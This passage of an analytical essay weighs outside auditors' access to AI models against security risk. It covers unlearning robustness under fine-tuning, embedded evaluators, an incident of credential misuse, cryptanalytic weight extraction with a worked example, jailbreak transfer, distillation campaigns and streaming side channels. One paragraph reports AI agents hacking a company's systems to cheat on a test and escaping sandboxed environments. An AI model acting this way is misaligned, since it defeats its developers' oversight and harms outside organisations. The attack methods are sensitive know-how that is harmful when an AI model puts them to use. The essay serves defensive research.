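| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An evaluator who tried only prompts on the first model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Prompts recovered about 5% of the lost accuracy and tampering recovered about 91%. TAR held up best, but its models struggled to write fluently.

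Fine-tuning was especially effective. It never took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step is probably too little to teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could warn evaluators about prompt attacks that nobody had tried yet. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the strongest prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Adding tampering results to the results of other prompt attacks modestly improved predictions of how well the strongest prompt attack would do, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

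Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts in a parallel experiment with nine models built on the same base, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack predicted success with the other.

These results all come from versions of one small model. An estimate that is nearly always high enough can still be far too high. If customers can only send prompts to the first model in the table, its score of 0.66 may reflect a danger that none of them could cause. The score matters more if someone steals the weights or the provider sells fine-tuning.

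The study also makes a stronger case for giving auditors fine-tuning access than access to activations. Attacks on activations helped to predict which models would be vulnerable to prompt attacks, but only the fine-tuning attacks reliably matched or beat the prompt attacks. Security staff could accept all of these results and still ask what access to activations would add. Casper co-wrote the study, the 2024 paper on audits, and the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so these three arguments for deeper access aren't fully independent.

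### What has been shown about the risks

Charnock and colleagues list several ways auditor access could lead to harm. For each one, there is good evidence that the access makes the harm possible, but much less evidence that an auditor would cause it.

| Risk | Shown | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked architecture | Log-probabilities revealed the width of several OpenAI models | An auditor would work out such details and leak them |
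| Misuse of a helpful-only model | Models without refusals answer harmful requests | An auditor would use one for a cyberattack |
| Leaked findings about safeguards | Auditors have found real flaws and written them down | An attacker would get the report before the company fixed the flaws |
| Knowledge carried between companies | Some evaluators work with several developers | A developer would gain something useful from a rival's evaluator |

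Charnock and colleagues themselves think leaks are unlikely.

The risk of exposing a model's architecture is the best documented, but ordinary customers could have carried out that attack. A company that already sells log-probabilities adds little to this risk by giving them to an auditor. The helpful-only model is different because customers can't normally get one. However, *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for tampering, reports that cheap methods of removing safety guardrails are increasingly accessible.

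Companies seem to take the last risk in the table seriously. Reuters reported in October 2026 that companies feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator who has seen how one company solved a problem can't easily forget it when advising another.

Charnock and colleagues also mention damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public. A threat model should keep this separate from the other risks. Otherwise, a company could count an accurate and useful audit report as a security incident.

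### What each safeguard limits

No single safeguard covers all of these risks.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Copying the weights directly | Misusing answers, reconstructing layers from activations |
| On-site work | Taking files or devices away | What people remember |
| Secure enclave | What each side sees of the other's material | What the agreed results reveal |
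| Zero-knowledge proof | Learning anything beyond the claim | Questions nobody thought to ask |
| Logging | Misusing access unnoticed | Harm before anyone reads the log |
| Expiring account | How long a login works | Misuse before it expires |

Remote access can go well beyond prompts. Researchers using the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, send it code that reads or changes a model's activations, and the service runs the code on its own machines. But it hosts open-weight models, so its record provides little evidence of how well such a service would protect secret weights.

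A remote interface also gives thieves another target on the network. On-site work avoids this. In a pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, sent one researcher each. According to CNA, OpenAI staff or other escorts accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building.

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's operator see inside. The company could load its model and the auditor could load private test questions, and neither would see the other's material. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

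With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a company could prove that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the weights. This works well for checks the auditor can specify in advance, but less well for exploration, because an auditor who notices something odd would need a new proof for each follow-up question. Charnock and colleagues think both tools must become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

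Other safeguards are ordinary workplace rules. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving each evaluator only the access their role requires and dividing sensitive duties between people. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which could reduce the flow of knowledge between companies. A company can also limit the damage from leaked findings by fixing flaws before anyone publishes them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked for time to do this in its principles for assessors.

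These measures also take up staff time, because a company needs people to escort visitors, review logs and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues list this as a problem separate from security.

### From testing models to working inside companies

Until recently, most outside evaluators' work ended once they had tested a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores and lists of known weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies provided their most capable internal models with unedited reasoning traces. The companies also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

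In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised deeper access for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first, and said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted independent evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material privately and publish their conclusions. On this view, giving auditors access creates a larger attack surface than secrecy but a smaller one than publication.

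Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out their promises differently. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

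The rule about architecture would be hard to keep if evaluators received raw activations. An evaluator could find the model's width by counting the entries in a single list of activations, and could probably infer the number of layers from the number of lists. Anthropic would have to relax the rule or run the experiments that need raw activations on the evaluator's behalf.

OpenAI announced agreements on November 16 with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on the project, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

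Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI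 hadn't kept Altman's promise.

Goodfire's role is the most relevant to activations, because it specialises in interpretability and will analyse OpenAI's models while they train. In January, Charnock and colleagues said they knew of no white-box evaluation of a closed model by outsiders. That statement would be out of date if Goodfire's analysis includes the models' internals, as seems likely. However, Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, so the public may see only part of what it finds.

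OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC story reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals aren't evidence that an evaluator misused anything.

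### A contractor's login

The closest thing to such evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises an April 2026 Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They located the model with the help of details from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

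Bloomberg based its report on an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, but did not confirm Bloomberg's whole account. It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor. The source said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity purposes, which would make this unauthorised use without a known attack.

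If the account is accurate, the group got in with an evaluator's login, which supports the worry that each extra organisation adds people whose accounts can be misused. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also described the incident as a warning about relying on vendors' systems to restrict a model. But none of these reports suggests that the group reached activations or weights. A contractor who could only send prompts would have posed much the same risk, so the case is better evidence about how Anthropic and its vendor controlled accounts than about how deep an auditor's access should be.

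Expiring accounts might have limited the damage. According to Fortune (2026), which also cited Bloomberg, the group still had access when the story appeared.

Some better-known incidents from 2026 didn't involve people abusing their access. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both as actions that the developers didn't intend. These incidents show that testing a powerful model can be dangerous even when everyone involved is honest, but counting them as abuses of access would make auditors look riskier than the evidence supports.

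### What would settle the dispute

The two sides could count both the confirmed incidents in which someone stole or misused an auditor's access and the findings that auditors could not have made with less access.

The first count is still too small to prove much. If each embedded assessment had a 14% chance of a leak, 20 assessments would still finish without one about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a leak rate of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 clean assessments. Some leaks would also go unnoticed, particularly if an evaluator remembered something useful and mentioned it to a rival.

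Incidents involving auditors also need to be compared with how often employees, customers and business partners misuse similar access. Anthropic already trusts its own risk-assessment staff with roughly the access it has given METR, so the six evaluators add to an existing risk. The comparison should also account for severity, since the theft of a helpful-only model could do more harm than a dozen leaked architectural details.

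On the other side, the pilot at OpenAI produced findings that fairly clearly needed deeper access. METR and Redwood found several flaws in the company's internal system for monitoring its agents. They had the system's code and documentation and could speak to some technical staff. Customers can't examine that system, so prompting the public model would have been a poor substitute. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

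An earlier finding is harder to classify. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the team understand the product's architecture, but it later tested the released version. A skilled outsider might have found the same vulnerabilities, though more slowly.

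Neither finding is reported to have depended on activations. The findings support giving auditors code, documents and early access, but the argument for giving them access to activations still relies mainly on research with open models.

A controlled trial could test this more directly. Two equally skilled teams would study the same closed model with prompts and fine-tuning and record what they found. One team would then get access to the model's activations, while the other continued as before for the same amount of time. If the team with activations then found important things that the other did not, that would be evidence in favour of activation access, especially if several trials gave the same result. The trial should also count the suspected dangers that each team showed to be false alarms, because Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false alarms too.

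The public can't count auditors' serious findings, or the times someone misused auditors' access, without help from the companies. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI removed. A company could protect the details and still publish both counts, along with the access each finding required.

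## How knowledge and access convert into each other

One objection to separating knowledge from access is that attackers can use one to gain the other. The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models used an ordinary account to learn a fact about the architecture, and an attacker with a copied encoder can test guesses without the provider's endpoint. If this were always easy, a description of what an attacker knows would be out of date soon after the attack began. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how hard it is to convert one into the other.

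### Recovering weights from answers

Query access converts into knowledge most easily when the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant. An input of all zeros returns the constant, and raising one input by 1 changes the output by that input's weight. If a model has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, an attacker can therefore recover every weight and the constant in 785 queries. Tramèr and colleagues extracted models of this kind in 2016.

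*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the idea to networks whose neurons use the *ReLU* function, max(0, z), which keeps a positive z and turns a negative one into 0. If an attacker moves the network's input along a straight line, the output follows a chain of straight segments. The slope changes only at *critical points*, where some neuron's z crosses zero.

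Suppose a service runs a network with two inputs and a single neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + 1

The attacker knows that there is one neuron but doesn't know any of the numbers. Five queries are enough.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 |

The output is flat at first and later rises by 6 for each unit of x₁. Extending the two straight pieces until they meet puts the critical point at x₁ = 2. The last query shows that each unit of x₂ lowers the output by 3. Only one function fits:

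f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 12) + 1

The attacker can't tell which two weights the original multiplies to get 6 (2 going into the neuron and 3 coming out). This doesn't matter, because the two formulas give the same output for every input.

In a larger network, the attacker compares slopes on neighbouring stretches of a line and keeps subdividing any stretch where the slope changes, as *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes. Measuring how much the slope changes in the direction of each input gives one neuron's weights, up to a common factor. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can account for its effect and start on the second.

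Signs are harder to recover. In the example, the flat side shows where the neuron is off. In a larger network, other neurons are active on both sides, and max(0, z) and max(0, −z) produce the same change of slope at zero. The 2020 attack had to guess the signs in deeper networks, which took time exponential in the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a polynomial-time method for recovering them and demonstrated it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

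These are some of the networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020:

| Parameters | Hidden layers | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 2 | 66,000 | 312 |
| 4,020 | 2 | 370,000 | 92 |
| 25,120 | 1 | 600,000 | 24 |
| 100,480 | 1 | 3.0 million | 30 |

Copying the largest network took less than an hour, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the method. Another attack from the same period needed about 4.2 million queries for the 210-parameter network, 64 times as many.

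Returning only a label makes extraction harder but doesn't always prevent it. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovered networks of up to 100,000 parameters from labels alone, in several hours on one processor core. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), that method takes exponential time and a later one takes polynomial time. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that the later method runs in polynomial time. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, since the attacker rarely finds an input that switches it off, and the problem gets exponentially worse as the network gets deeper.

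None of these attacks comes close to working on a frontier language model. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit any numbers as input and see raw outputs computed to 64-bit precision. A chatbot's customer sends tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, and gets back text or a few rounded log-probabilities. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives size and 16-bit precision as reasons the attacks fail even on its own convolutional networks. Carlini and colleagues also say that an activation function without straight segments would defeat their attack, and language models contain smooth operations such as softmax.

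Cryptanalytic extraction attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture. Someone with an account and the design documents could start at once, while someone with only an account would first have to work out the architecture. These attacks therefore convert access into knowledge only for an attacker who already has some knowledge. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) attempts to remove that requirement.

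### Practising on a stand-in

An attacker who can make only a few queries, or wants to avoid notice, can develop an attack on a surrogate model and then transfer it to the target. The search may take millions of attempts, but the target's provider sees only the finished attack. Against undefended image classifiers, the best such attack worked more than 90% of the time. Knowing facts about the target helps the attacker choose a surrogate likely to make the same mistakes.

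Surrogate models can replace a lot of access. In Suya and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, adding four surrogates to the Square Attack reduced the number of queries by an average of about 2,200 per image.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open chatbots to find strings of text that made those chatbots answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5, though rarely on Claude 2. Providers have since replaced those models, so the exact success rates are weak evidence about current models.

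More recent evidence suggests that seeing the target's answers helps an attacker more than having a surrogate's weights. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Gradient-based attacks, which require the weights of some model, were less reliable than methods that work directly on text. Human testers, who need no weights, did very well.

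A surrogate, like a stolen copy of the weights, gives an attacker no way into the live service. Passwords and API keys (the secret strings that identify a customer's software) do, because anyone who learns one gets access immediately. The group that reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview got in with an evaluator's credentials. However, a provider can cancel a stolen key, unlike a leaked fact about the architecture.

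### What thousands of accounts can buy

Some attackers have no special knowledge and only ordinary access, but a very large budget. For example, several companies have accused rivals of secretly *distilling* their models, which means training another model on the original model's answers. Developers also routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

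Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives larger figures. Some of the periods it covers overlap with those in the June letter, so the totals can't be added together.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
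| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The number of accounts matters because providers often set limits per account. The June figures cover 45 days, so the average account sent about 26 exchanges a day, fewer than many honest developers send. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account, which should be easier to notice. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. One proxy service described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

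An attacker can buy a model's outputs instead of using an account to query it. SenseTime, another Chinese company, reportedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't have to query Claude to get them.

None of this required knowing how Claude is built. These companies knew no more about the model than a new user does, but they could obtain something that a new user couldn't. Even if the ReLU attack worked on language models, using the same 151 million queries to recover weights would yield only about 5 million parameters at 30 queries each, less than a thousandth of a 7-billion-parameter model.

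It's unclear how much the companies gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the improvement "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify it precisely. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Nobody outside the companies yet knows how many exchanges it takes to copy a given ability.

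Anthropic also made most of the attributions itself, based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It competes with the firms it accuses, and it used the February findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

Others have made similar claims. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee on February 12, 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and that Chinese firms were using third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google also published an account of distillation attempts in 2026, according to Anthropic.

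*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) then named six companies and listed GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets, as well as Claude. This supports the general accusation, but some of the details don't fit together. The report includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

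The three companies accused in February hadn't responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Computer Weekly pointed out that American developers themselves face accusations of training on data without permission, and Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement alongside its complaint. Those objections concern whether the complaint is fair and don't contradict its figures.

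Providers can respond by making exchanges harder to collect, through identity checks and bans, or less useful for training. Claude, for example, now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, although a provider that suspects the wrong customer would give an honest developer worse answers.

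Attackers also compare how hard different models are to exploit. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to distill cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

### Listening without an account

An eavesdropper may have no account and no knowledge of the model. Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but adds only a fixed amount to the length of each piece. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can therefore see how long each piece is and when it arrives.

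Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to identify only the topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that rewards both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms.

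They also projected the results to a network where only one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering. For 17 models, they report that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without wrongly flagging any others.

That projection is weaker than it sounds. If they kept a fifth of the unrelated questions for testing, they had about 2,343. A single false alarm among those would scale up to 4.27 in 10,000, and an eavesdropper who found half of the target conversations would be right

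0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%

of the time. This is exactly the figure they give for four of the models. A projected 100% therefore probably means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,300 conversations, which is too few to establish what would happen in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the projections conservatively, and they tested only one topic.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each streamed piece. On one model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time or inserting fake packets lowered the score by a similar amount on a model that was hard to protect. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and batching have made Weiss and colleagues' token-length attack ineffective, and that topic classifiers work only if the user's prompt resembles the prompts in their training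 data.

The eavesdropper most needs a place on the network, which neither the model's weights nor an account provides. An account can help the eavesdropper collect the recordings of the model's traffic needed to train the classifier.

Some timing leaks also give an attacker with an ordinary account knowledge about other customers rather than about the model. Services often store recent work so that they can answer a repeated prompt faster. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Zheng and colleagues showed that a customer who shares a server with other people can send guesses at their prompts and infer from unusually quick replies what they asked.

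### When a secret should count as known

A threat model should treat information as known from the start if an attacker can use their access to get all of it with little effort or money, and in a way that is hard to notice. For example, if 785 ordinary queries reveal every weight of a linear model and the service allows 1,000, the threat model should assume the attacker knows the weights. The same applies to a language model's width if any customer can measure it for a dollar.

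Most of the other trades between knowledge and access are limited. Recovering weights takes substantial resources even for small networks and doesn't work on large language models. Distillation copies some of a model's behaviour but not its design, and a surrogate lets an attacker practise but doesn't provide access to the target. Large campaigns can also attract attention. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. In these cases, attackers who start with different knowledge or access will still have different capabilities for most of the attack, so it's worth describing knowledge and access separately.

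A threat model that relies on query limits to prevent model extraction needs to state the total number of queries an attacker can make across all accounts, and it needs to be updated when somebody finds a method that takes fewer queries. If a service allows each account a million queries, a customer with one account couldn't extract the 100,480-parameter network by the 2020 method, but someone with three accounts could.
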